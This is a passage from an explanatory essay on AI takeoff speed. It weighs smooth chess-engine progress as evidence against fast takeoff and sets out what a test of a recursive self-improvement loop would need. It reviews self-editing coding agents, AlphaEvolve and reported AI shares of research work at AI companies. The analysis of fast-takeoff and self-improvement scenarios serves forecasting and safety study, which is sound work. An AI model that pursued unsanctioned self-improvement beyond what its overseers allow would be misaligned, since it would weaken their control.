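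Another simplification has the opposite effect. The conversion counts every doubling of computing power as 99 points, but a doubling adds fewer points as engines get stronger. Ten points gained in 2023 therefore probably represent a larger improvement in efficiency than ten points gained in 2013. Treating them as equal makes progress seem to slow more than it did, which raises β and lowers r. The ratings could bias the estimate either way, although the direct comparison suggests they made it somewhat too high.

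### Do returns in chess carry over to AI?

Even a perfect estimate of r for Stockfish would cover only one program over about ten years. Returns in other fields seem to vary widely. Estimates for the American economy are around 0.25 to 0.32, while median estimates for software range from 0.83 to 3.54. Much of this spread may come from poor data, but these estimates give no reason to think that a single value of r applies to all research.

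Epoch AI's case for relying on chess is that it has the best data, although chess is distant from AI research. Computer vision is much closer in subject and has a higher estimate, but that estimate rests on a single growth rate. It seems reasonable to use both the fairly precise chess estimate and the vaguer vision estimate, with a central value for AI somewhere around 1 and a range much wider than the one for Stockfish.

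AI research might have higher returns than chess research. Stockfish's developers work on one task, within rules that never change, and they inherited decades of earlier work on search. AI researchers can look for improvements in many more places, including new kinds of training data and new tasks. When one line of work stops producing gains, they can move to another, which would keep β low.

Chess research also has advantages that AI research lacks. A developer can measure whether a change to Stockfish helps by running many short games. In AI, an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and checking it at full size can require an expensive training run. Chess programmers also had computers that kept getting faster and cheaper. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms.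 A loop that improved only software would lose that help, so its returns could be lower than estimates based on past progress.

Eth and Davidson apply a similar model to AI research, weighing the feedback from increasingly powerful systems against diminishing returns. Any such calculation assumes that returns measured with human researchers still hold when AI systems take over the work. This assumption is most plausible at the start, when the systems would act much like additional staff under human direction. If the systems later found very different ways of doing research, the returns could change, and a record of human effort, in chess or elsewhere, would be a poorer guide.

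## Does smooth chess progress count against a fast takeoff at all?

Estimating r takes a detailed record of tests and some statistics. People who cite chess as evidence against a fast takeoff usually rely on a simpler fact, that ratings rose smoothly with no sudden large jumps. How strongly this counts against a fast takeoff depends on why the takeoff would be fast.

### What each mechanism would have done to chess

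People have proposed at least three mechanisms for a fast takeoff. In a research loop, AI systems would do more and more of the research, which would speed up progress. A single large insight would make AI much better at once, whoever had it. In a hardware overhang, there is already enough computing power for a very capable system, but nobody has written software that uses it well. Ability could jump as soon as someone wrote that software.

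The mechanisms can also combine. Yudkowsky imagines several ways a run of self-improvement could begin. One is a breakthrough that lets an AI redesign more of its own algorithms. Another is a wealthy backer who provides an unprecedented amount of computing power for algorithms that can make some use of it.

The smooth rise in chess ratings is evidence against a mechanism for fast takeoff only if that mechanism would have made the rise less smooth. A loop in which AI systems do the research that improves them would not have done so, because chess engines did no research.

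Large insights are different, because they could have happened in chess. If they were common in software, the ratings should contain some large jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals. At 54 points a year, a ten-year jump in chess would be 540 points. The largest jump AI Impacts found in the Swedish ratings equaled four years of progress, and the jump from Stockfish's first neural network equaled less than two. Chess is therefore evidence against frequent large insights, at least in fields where many people have long worked on one measurable skill.

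Hippke's follow-up to his experiments, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the overhang in chess at about ten years. If someone had released Stockfish 8 in 1997, the top rating would have jumped by almost 600 points, even on the PCs of the time.

No such jump happened because nobody found all the improvements at once. Chess had a large overhang, since computers were already fast enough for much better play, but programmers added the improvements one at a time over two decades, so ratings rose gradually.

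If AI systems had done two decades of chess programming in a year, ratings could have risen by those 600 points that year on the same computers. In practice it might have taken longer, because testing some of the improvements required faster computers, but the overhang itself didn't determine how fast ratings rose.

Chess also provides evidence about Yudkowsky's scenario in which a wealthy backer adds computing power to existing software. In Hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 gained about 920 points when its computing power rose 16-fold from roughly 4 million instructions a second. A 16-fold increase from 8.7 billion added only about 120 points. So in chess, a sudden increase in computing power would cause a large jump in strength only if the program had very little computing power to begin with.

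### What a 20-year lead was worth

Christiano used Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 champion, to estimate how far better software could put one project ahead of its rivals. He concluded that a project with a 20-year lead in chess software could have matched the leading program while spending about one-fiftieth as much on computing. If that advantage grew at a steady rate, software efficiency rose by about 22 percent a year, so a one-year lead would have cut computing needs by about 18 percent and a five-year lead by about 62 percent. A single insight would have had to be worth many years of everyone else's work to put a chess project far ahead.

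The 50-fold figure applies to the standard of play in 1995. Christiano noted that the ratio would be much more extreme in a comparison with Deep Blue. It would also be much larger at today's standard. The figure doesn't measure how long AI systems would take to produce 20 years' worth of software improvements.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's objection to extrapolating trends such as the chess ratings comes from economics. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way forecasters used the Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Economists had observed it while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to keep inflation down. When the Federal Reserve began to accept more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued more broadly that forecasters should model what stays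 the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

For chess, Yudkowsky suggests describing progress as a function of computing resources and the total time that human engineers have spent on the algorithms. That function also depends on the engineers' ability, which doesn't show up in the rating curve because it stayed about the same throughout. Those engineers, with ever faster computers, achieved a trend of 54 points a year. If they had kept getting better themselves, there would be no particular reason to expect the same trend.

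He gives the extreme case of minds that run a million times as fast as human brains and so could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Even if they had to wait for factories and experiments, the 18 months people needed for each new generation of chips would be a poor guide to how long these minds would take.

The Lucas critique removes a reason to expect the old pace, but it doesn't imply that progress would speed up.

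### Hanson's reply

Hanson distrusts this kind of modeling because people can easily invent hidden causes. He prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts a new case from the results of similar past cases and ignores its details. In experiments, people more accurately estimated when they would finish their Christmas shopping by recalling when they had finished the year before than by picturing how they would do it.

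Hanson argues that where people know little, they should rely on ideas that have worked where they know a lot. He says new abstractions should "first show their value nearby".

An outside view can also predict fast change. Hanson looked at four past transitions to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. Someone who compares AI with chess engines is also taking an outside view, but will expect something much slower.

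Yudkowsky considers it a serious weakness of the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, that people can choose different comparisons for the same event. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence with Moore's Law, while one online commenter compared it with beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which have ever come true. Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, but he expects it to do worse when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

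The work on Stockfish partly meets Hanson's demand. The Jones law includes the rising difficulty of further progress, which is the kind of hidden quantity he distrusts. But when Erdil and colleagues tried the law on chess, the version in which research mattered predicted later progress better than the version in which it didn't. The concept of returns to research (r) has therefore shown some value on a familiar case, so by Hanson's standard chess is a reasonable place to look for r. Loop strength (κ) was zero in chess, so a different familiar case is needed to show its value and estimate it.

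### Do weaker versions come first?

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues more specifically for gradual change. People try to make technology useful, so a very powerful version usually follows a slightly worse one that is already nearly as useful. He argues that the same applies to self-improvement, so some AI will be mediocre at it before any AI is great at it. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he calls this a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing.

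Chess fits the claim about weaker versions very well, because programs passed through every level from beginner to world champion. Programmers were also trying to raise playing strength directly, and Christiano expects smooth progress in the features people are trying to improve. He thinks other features can change quickly because nobody is working on them, which is how he explains the great difference in technological ability between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, so he sees little reason to expect a similar leap in AI, which people will design to be useful.

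Yudkowsky replies that the leap still happened. It shows that a fairly small change to a brain can open up many new abilities at once, and an AI project might find such a change.

Chess ratings can't settle this because they measure only one skill. AlphaZero was only somewhat stronger at chess than Stockfish 8, but the same method also learned shogi, for which Stockfish's handwritten rules for scoring chess positions were useless. The advance was modest by the measure chess programmers cared about, but much larger as a step towards more general programs.

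Yudkowsky also denies that smooth improvement in a technology leads to smooth effects on the world. He asks which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much. In chess, match results can change abruptly even when an engine improves steadily. Suppose an engine gains 54 points a year and plays a 100-game match against the same champion every year. If we ignore draws, it has about a 6 percent chance of winning the match when it is 50 points behind, and about a 91 percent chance when it is 50 points ahead. The engine gains those 100 points in less than two years.

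The important step in the argument about self-improvement is from greater ability to more help with research. Chess gives no evidence that this help grows gradually, because engines became far stronger while contributing almost nothing to the design of new methods. A smooth rise in ability is therefore compatible with a κ that stays at zero, rises slowly or jumps.

Yudkowsky cites Go as a counterexample to smooth progress, because AlphaGo broke the trend with what he considers a small amount of new technology. Christiano would first ask how much research spending had changed. Large gains are easier to find in a neglected problem, and computer Go had gone from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He expects companies to spend enormous sums on AI before any takeoff, which would leave fewer easy gains for any one project. If he is right, AI should look more like chess, where many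 programmers had competed for decades, than like Go before DeepMind.

### Crossing the threshold gradually

Yudkowsky argues that even if AI's help with research grew gradually, its effects might not. He points out that a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves completely differently from one in which each leads to 1.001.

However, a small step across the threshold is explosive only if rounds are very short, because the two piles take many rounds to diverge. After ten rounds, the first has about 1 percent fewer neutrons than at the start and the other about 1 percent more. After 10,000 rounds, the first has almost none left, while the other has about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Without delayed neutrons, 10,000 rounds take less than a second in a pile. If each round of AI research took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years.

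The Jones model gives a similar result. With the values for Stockfish, r × κ passes 1 when κ reaches about 1.21. If software efficiency takes two years to double when κ is 1, and κ then rises by 0.2 with each further doubling, the first six doublings take about 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 years. Progress speeds up only gradually as r × κ passes 1, but κ keeps rising, and the tenth doubling takes only about two months. The first five doublings take more than eight years in total, and the last five take about two and a half.

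A gradual rise in κ would therefore give people some warning, but progress could still become very fast. Christiano accepts this, and says that once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take only six months, and the one after that three. He has also argued that the loop can pass its threshold well before takeoff, while progress is still slow by human standards. On this view, forecasters should watch how fast AI research is already moving rather than wait for a sudden break.

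*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls growth of this kind "continuous, but fast". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than its neighbors but which nobody would want to ski down. In Tom Davidson's forecast, discussed in the same post, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

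Gradual automation doesn't necessarily make κ rise evenly, either. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research would be roughly like doubling the number of researchers, because people could concentrate on the rest. Automating 90 percent would be like having ten times as many. The essay predicts that the effect will be spread out, because AI won't reach human level at every task at once. But by the same arithmetic, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies the effective workforce by 1/(1 − f), so going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it, as automating the first half did. Steady automation could have modest effects for years and much larger ones near the end, until a shortage of chips limited them.

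The essay mainly argues that a loop may be too weak to sustain itself at all. In its example, a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 percent more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. Reinvesting the savings won't fund faster and faster improvement. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* suggests that a loop might be strong enough only for a while, because weak AI systems can't help much and later systems face improvements that are too hard to find.

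Sudden change is still possible even if ability rises smoothly. Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use capable AI for AI research, or can't use it for unrelated reasons, and then one day start. In the Jones model, κ would stay low for years and then jump.

### How much should smooth ratings change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far evidence should change a belief. The new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence D is

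P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / [P(H) × P(D | H) + P(not H) × P(D | not H)].

Here D is the smooth rise of chess ratings. All the probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that AI will have a strong research loop. Chess had no such loop, so a smooth rise in chess ratings is equally likely whether or not AI will have one, say with a probability of 0.7. After taking the smooth ratings into account, the probability of a strong loop is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7), which is still 50 percent.

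Suppose the same person gives a 50 percent chance that large insights are common in software. Smooth chess ratings have a probability of 0.3 if large insights are common and 0.8 if they aren't. After seeing smooth ratings, the person's estimate falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27 percent. Someone who started at 5 percent would go down to about 2 percent. AI Impacts regards large jumps as extremely rare in technology generally, so anyone who starts from that base rate will learn little more from chess.

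Using 0.3 also assumes that people would have cited chess however its ratings had turned out. If they instead looked through many fields and picked the smoothest, they would probably have found a smooth one even in a world full of large insights. If we use 0.6 to account for this, belief in large insights falls only to 43 percent. A search for jumps across many technologies, like the one AI Impacts made, is less affected by this problem.

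Smooth ratings can also indirectly affect belief in a strong research loop, if that belief depends on how common large insights are. Someone might expect stronger loops if large insights are common, because an AI researcher could find a few that greatly improved its successor. Suppose this person gives a strong loop a 60 percent chance if large insights are common and 40 percent if they aren't. Before looking at chess, they consider both cases equally likely, so the overall chance of a strong loop is 50 percent. Once their belief that large insights are common drops to 27 percent, the overall chance falls to 0.27 × 60 + 0.73 × 40, or about 45 percent.

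Smooth chess progress could also be evidence for a strong loop. AI systems might be especially good at trying thousands of small changes, as Stockfish's developers do, and less good at finding rare, deep ideas. If so, a strong loop would be more likely where progress comes from small improvements. If the 60 and 40 percent figures were swapped, the same smooth ratings would raise belief in a strong loop to about 55 percent.

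## What would a domain need to test the feedback loop?

Smooth chess ratings are only indirect evidence about a research feedback loop, because computer chess never had one. A direct test needs a field where greater capability feeds back into research and researchers can measure the effect. In the Jones model, self-sustaining acceleration requires r × κ to exceed 1. Factors other than a strong loop can also make a growth curve bend upwards or flatten, and the model helps identify what a test has to control for.

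### Six requirements

The capability must be an input to its own improvement. Otherwise κ is zero and there is no loop to measure. Chess doesn't meet this requirement because stronger engines improved only the training data.

The capability must also supply enough of the research to have a visible effect, and its share must vary. If machines do 2 percent of the research, doubling their output raises the total by only 2 percent, which the ordinary unevenness of progress would hide. The share must vary because a constant loop is hard to distinguish from easier research. In the model, the exponent of A is λκ − β. If λ is 0.392, an exponent of −0.476 fits a field with no loop and a β of 0.476 as well as it fits one with a κ of 1 and a β of 0.868. Researchers could estimate β from a period without machine research, and then κ from a later period with it. The long chess record includes no period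 with machine research.

Researchers must hold outside inputs fixed or measure them well enough to subtract their effect. A loop with an r × κ of one half doubles long-run growth, but so does doubling the growth rate of outside inputs without a loop. Chess does fairly well here because records of processor speeds go back decades and Fishtest's test counts give a rough measure of research.

A test also has to follow several turns of the loop, with each improvement helping to produce the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's money now earns money, but his income rises only once, to $100,500. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvested 80 percent of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4 percent a year and more than double in 20 years.

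Early turns may not show whether a loop is fading or growing. Suppose a first improvement of 10 percent leads to a second of 9 percent in a fading loop and 11 percent in a growing one. If measurements can be off by two percentage points, the second turn isn't enough to distinguish the loops. If the same ratios continue, the gains on the fifth turn are about 6.6 and 14.6 percent, which are far enough apart to distinguish. Stockfish has had hundreds of improvements, but none was a turn of a research loop.

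The domain must leave room to improve, and no fixed part of the process can hold back the rest. An agent that already solves 90 percent of a benchmark can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good it is at improving itself. Its progress would flatten just as it would if the feedback loop were weak. Chess engines are still improving, though draws narrow the gaps between their ratings.

The last requirement is a comparison with progress without the loop. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because the system and its improver, the procedure that proposes changes to it, often change together. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two systems with the same score. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first system and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver worked on the first and a later improver on the second, the later one would look eight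 times as good, although both are equally effective.

Their remedy is a swap test, in which researchers apply the earlier and the later improver to the same starting system, give both the same budget, and evaluate the results on tasks that weren't used in the selection. Chess can provide only one side of a comparison, a long history of progress without the feedback loop.

### What result would count?

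If a later improver wins a swap test, κ is probably above zero. Whether progress accelerates also depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find. With the Stockfish values of β and λ, when efficiency doubles, rising difficulty cuts the growth rate to 72 percent of its earlier level if the improver stays the same. With a κ of 1, the better improver works 31 percent faster from the same starting point. Multiplying 1.31 by 0.72 gives 0.94, so growth still slows. With a κ of 1.5, the improver works 50 percent faster, the product is 1.08, and growth speeds up.

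With these values, a later improver would have to be more than 39 percent faster than the earlier one after each doubling. Exceeding that level over several doublings, with outside inputs fixed, would be strong evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. Chen and colleagues similarly ask that claims of compounding gains be supported by repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows, with the total cost reported.

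If a later improver did no better than an earlier one from the same starting point, that would be evidence against any feedback loop. An advantage that stayed below the 39 percent threshold would indicate a loop that helps but can't sustain acceleration. Both results would be weak evidence if the system had little room left to improve, so researchers would have to check that a different improver, or people, could still find large gains.

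### Computers that help to design computers

Engineers have used computers to design faster computers through many generations of chips. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, argued that this already made Moore's Law recursive. Yudkowsky proposed two thought experiments to check how strong the effect was. In one, Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. In the other, they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they gained the speed but none of the knowledge.

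Yudkowsky guessed that neither change would matter much. The doubling time for chips might be 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because computing was a small expense for Intel next to salaries and factories, and probably wasn't what limited its engineers. Ten years of Moore's Law make computers about 100 times faster. If a hundredfold change in speed changes the pace of research by only 5 or 6 percent, λκ is about 0.012. Even with Stockfish's low λ, κ would then be around 0.03, and acceleration would require an r above 30.

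These numbers all depend on a guess by someone who acknowledged not working in the industry. One reader objected that engineers have to simulate a new chip before making it, and that computers from 1998 could not simulate a modern design. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines at modest cost, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Another reader thought the bottleneck was getting ever-smaller circuits to work reliably in production.

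The objection about simulation may be right even if the feedback loop is weak. Designing a chip with a billion transistors may be impossible on an old computer, but a computer ten times faster than today's wouldn't necessarily speed up the work much. Engineers may need better computers each generation just to keep up with the growing complexity of their designs.

Industry-wide data give some support to Yudkowsky's conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that semiconductor progress, like progress in agriculture, falls well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so steady growth has required ever more research effort. The estimates are this low even though engineers were using faster and faster computers during those decades, and any help from those computers that wasn't counted as research effort would have made progress look easier. Chips could still have an r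 above 1, because a small κ can keep r × κ low.

More recent design software does some of the engineers' work. Synthesis tools turn a written description of a circuit into a layout of logic gates and remove waste. In 2025, a language-model system at Google DeepMind removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's TPUs. The designers confirmed that the change was correct, but the synthesis tools had independently found the same waste. The system's edit therefore came earlier in the design process but may not have improved the finished chip. A test of the loop would need to measure how much faster engineers work with such tools, which this example doesn't do.

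### Gemini's training code

AlphaEvolve, the system that edited the circuit, also comes closer to improving itself. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and keeps a database of earlier programs to build on. One of its tasks was to speed up Gemini's training.

Training a model involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The program that does this, called a kernel, divides each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the tables and the chip's memory. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system of that name wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes. The researchers collected table shapes from real use, gave the system half of them to work with and tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule that experts had written,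 and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent.

The 23 percent speedup reduced total training time by much less because the kernel accounts for only part of that time. Running 23 percent faster cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19 percent. If that saving equals 1 percent of all training time, the kernel took up about 5 percent of the total, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

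A 1 percent saving is like the single bond, because every later training run benefits but the benefit doesn't grow. If efficiency were rising at Stockfish's 55 percent a year, a one-time gain of 1 percent would put progress about a week ahead of schedule and leave its pace unchanged. Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which continuously recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. This benefit is also steady, and it becomes a loop only if the extra computing helps to find further savings.

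The engineering time saved could matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a smaller saving, from weeks to days. If AlphaEvolve can save time like this in many kinds of research, it raises the research input as well as the efficiency of one program. But kernel engineering suits it unusually well, because a computer can quickly measure the speed of each attempt.

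The AlphaEvolve results show two links of the loop. When the researchers replaced AlphaEvolve's mixture of models with a single small one, it did worse at finding fast methods for multiplying matrices, so a better model makes a better improver. The kernel result shows that the improver can make training more efficient. The researchers did not measure whether the more efficient training produced a Gemini that made AlphaEvolve better, or by how much. The effect of a 1 percent saving would probably be too small to detect.

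### Agents that rewrite their own code

Coding agents can go through many turns in a few days, because editing an agent's code is much quicker than training a model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a language model and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version relies on trials. Each round has four steps:

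1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, usually one with a high score and few working descendants.
2. A separate language model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the improvement.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software, up from 20 percent at the start. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent, but the best agent scored only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some of this drop is expected, because the highest score on a small sample usually reflects luck as well as ability.

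The agents gained more precise editing tools and learned to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Repeated attempts can raise a score by using more computing on each task, so some of the gain may not have come from better use of the same resources.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, did all the editing. It reached 39 percent on SWE-bench and 28 percent on Polyglot. A fixed editor therefore accounts for 19 of the 30 points the self-editing version gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot. Progress with the fixed editor tapered off quickly, while the self-editing version continued to improve. Three runs of the self-editing version on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage there doesn't appear to come from one lucky run.

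The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the loop. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 when the editor could change and about $10,000 when it was fixed, so the extra spending may explain some of the 11-point difference. The two editors also soon had different agents to work on, so the result isn't a swap test. It shows that letting the editor change helped over the whole run, but not that the later editors were better from the same starting point.

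Feedback can also make later versions worse. Without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest working version, and the score on SWE-bench reached just 23 percent. A bad edit made the next agent worse at editing, and the agents could not go back to an earlier version.

The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The agents could change how they used the model but could not make it more capable. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent, its SWE-bench score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent with no further self-editing. On Polyglot, the best agent's code raised another model's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, and a third's from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agents. The SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

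Related systems differ in what they let the agent change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Dalek* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also change their procedure for making changes. It also discusses STOP, an earlier program that improved its own improver. STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so whether self-editing helps can depend on the fixed model. *Dalek* also cites a finding that, with the same budget, automatically editing agents' code doesn't consistently beat using more computing per task.

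### Does improvement itself speed up?

A few experiments from 2026 test the improver directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², which the company built to improve a research agent. One agent proposes changes to a second agent's code. The second agent then works on AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system keeps the change if that agent's score on hidden data goes up.

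In eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four changes. These counts alone are weak evidence of progress, because a system that accepts every higher-scoring change will sometimes accept one that scored higher by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that 99 useless changes would produce about 4.2 acceptances on average, if the errors in the scores are independent. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

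The main run did not test the loop, however, because the engineers' agent proposed all the changes. The agent under development became better at research but never took over improving its successor. The accepted changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They showed no sign of becoming more frequent, which is what one would expect when the improver stays the same.

Srikanth and colleagues then gave the job to the agent from step 47 in what they call an ignition test. The new improver and the engineers' agent each made three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same code. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The new improver got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, so it might have worked faster. The researchers call this result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs, and more would have cost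 too much. The test found no large advantage for the new improver but was too small to rule out a moderate one.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a clearer result for a system with an extra layer that rewrites the improver. Starting from the same system, with the same budget and hidden tests, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, or 47 percent more. This suggests that κ is above zero. But over five rounds, the gains shrank with or without rewriting. They fell to 1.5 points or less in round five with rewriting and in round four without it.

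That pattern fits a loop that helps but doesn't sustain itself. It could also reflect a ceiling, since the paper attributes the decline to the loop's fixed base, and gains depend on how much of the code around the model is still worth changing. The comparison covers only one system. Because the layer that rewrites the improver has a separate budget, the 47 percent doesn't show whether the rewriting was worth the resources it used.

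Tests of this quality are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies evaluate two or more reruns of the whole loop. Classifying the improver comparisons takes some judgement, and two independent readings agreed on the type in 81 percent of cases, so the count of four could shift a little.

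### Chess and the three cases compared

The entries for coding agents describe the best experiments of that kind, and no single experiment earns all of them.

| Requirement | Chess | Chip design | AlphaEvolve | Self-editing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability feeds its own improvement | No, only training data | Yes, through design software | Yes, Gemini proposes changes to its training code | Yes, but only to the code around the model |
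| Share of research is large and varies | No, always zero | Probably small | Large for one kernel, unknown overall | Large, and varied between runs |
| Outside inputs are fixed or measured | Partly | Partly | Not for Gemini's progress as a whole | Mostly, though some budgets differ |
| Several turns observed | None of a research loop | Many | No complete turn measured | A few |
| No ceiling or fixed bottleneck | Mostly, but draws compress ratings | No, factories and production limit the pace | No, the kernel is about 5 percent of training time | No, the model stays fixed |
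| Comparison without the loop | Only the side without the loop | Thought experiments only | None | Yes, in a few studies |

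## Does AI research now provide that test?

Self-editing agents can change only the code around a fixed language model, but companies that train such models can also improve the model itself. Their researchers use the latest model to write code, run experiments and fix faults, and the results go into its successor. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel was one small example, but models now help with most of the work. AI research therefore meets the requirement that chess never met, because more capable models help with the research that makes their successors more capable, though it is much harder to say how much they help.

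### How much of the work do AI systems do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic also publishes an index that covers research as well as coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and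 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent for March, so nearly all of the rise came within five months. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

AI research can speed up long before AI does all the work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

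OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agent work had totaled less time than human work.

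People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These figures suggest that AI systems do a large and rapidly changing share of the work, which is necessary for a test of recursive self-improvement. They don't show how much faster the research goes as a result.

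### Why faster coding isn't faster research

Claude's share of a company's code can rise without the company producing more code. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of them, Claude's share is 80 percent, but the total is still 100 lines. Anthropic did produce more code, but more code doesn't necessarily accomplish more.

Even if all the extra code is useful, research includes steps that coding agents speed up much less. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 65 percent as long, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as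 quickly as Claude writes it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. But the company does have some evidence about judgement, from comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

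Completing a research project is harder than choosing the next step. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts by language models to do research autonomously. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found a range of weaknesses, both in taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to show how often models fail at either.

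METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. Based on interviews with people who had worked on the problem, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labor. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns then diminished much faster than people's did. The agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

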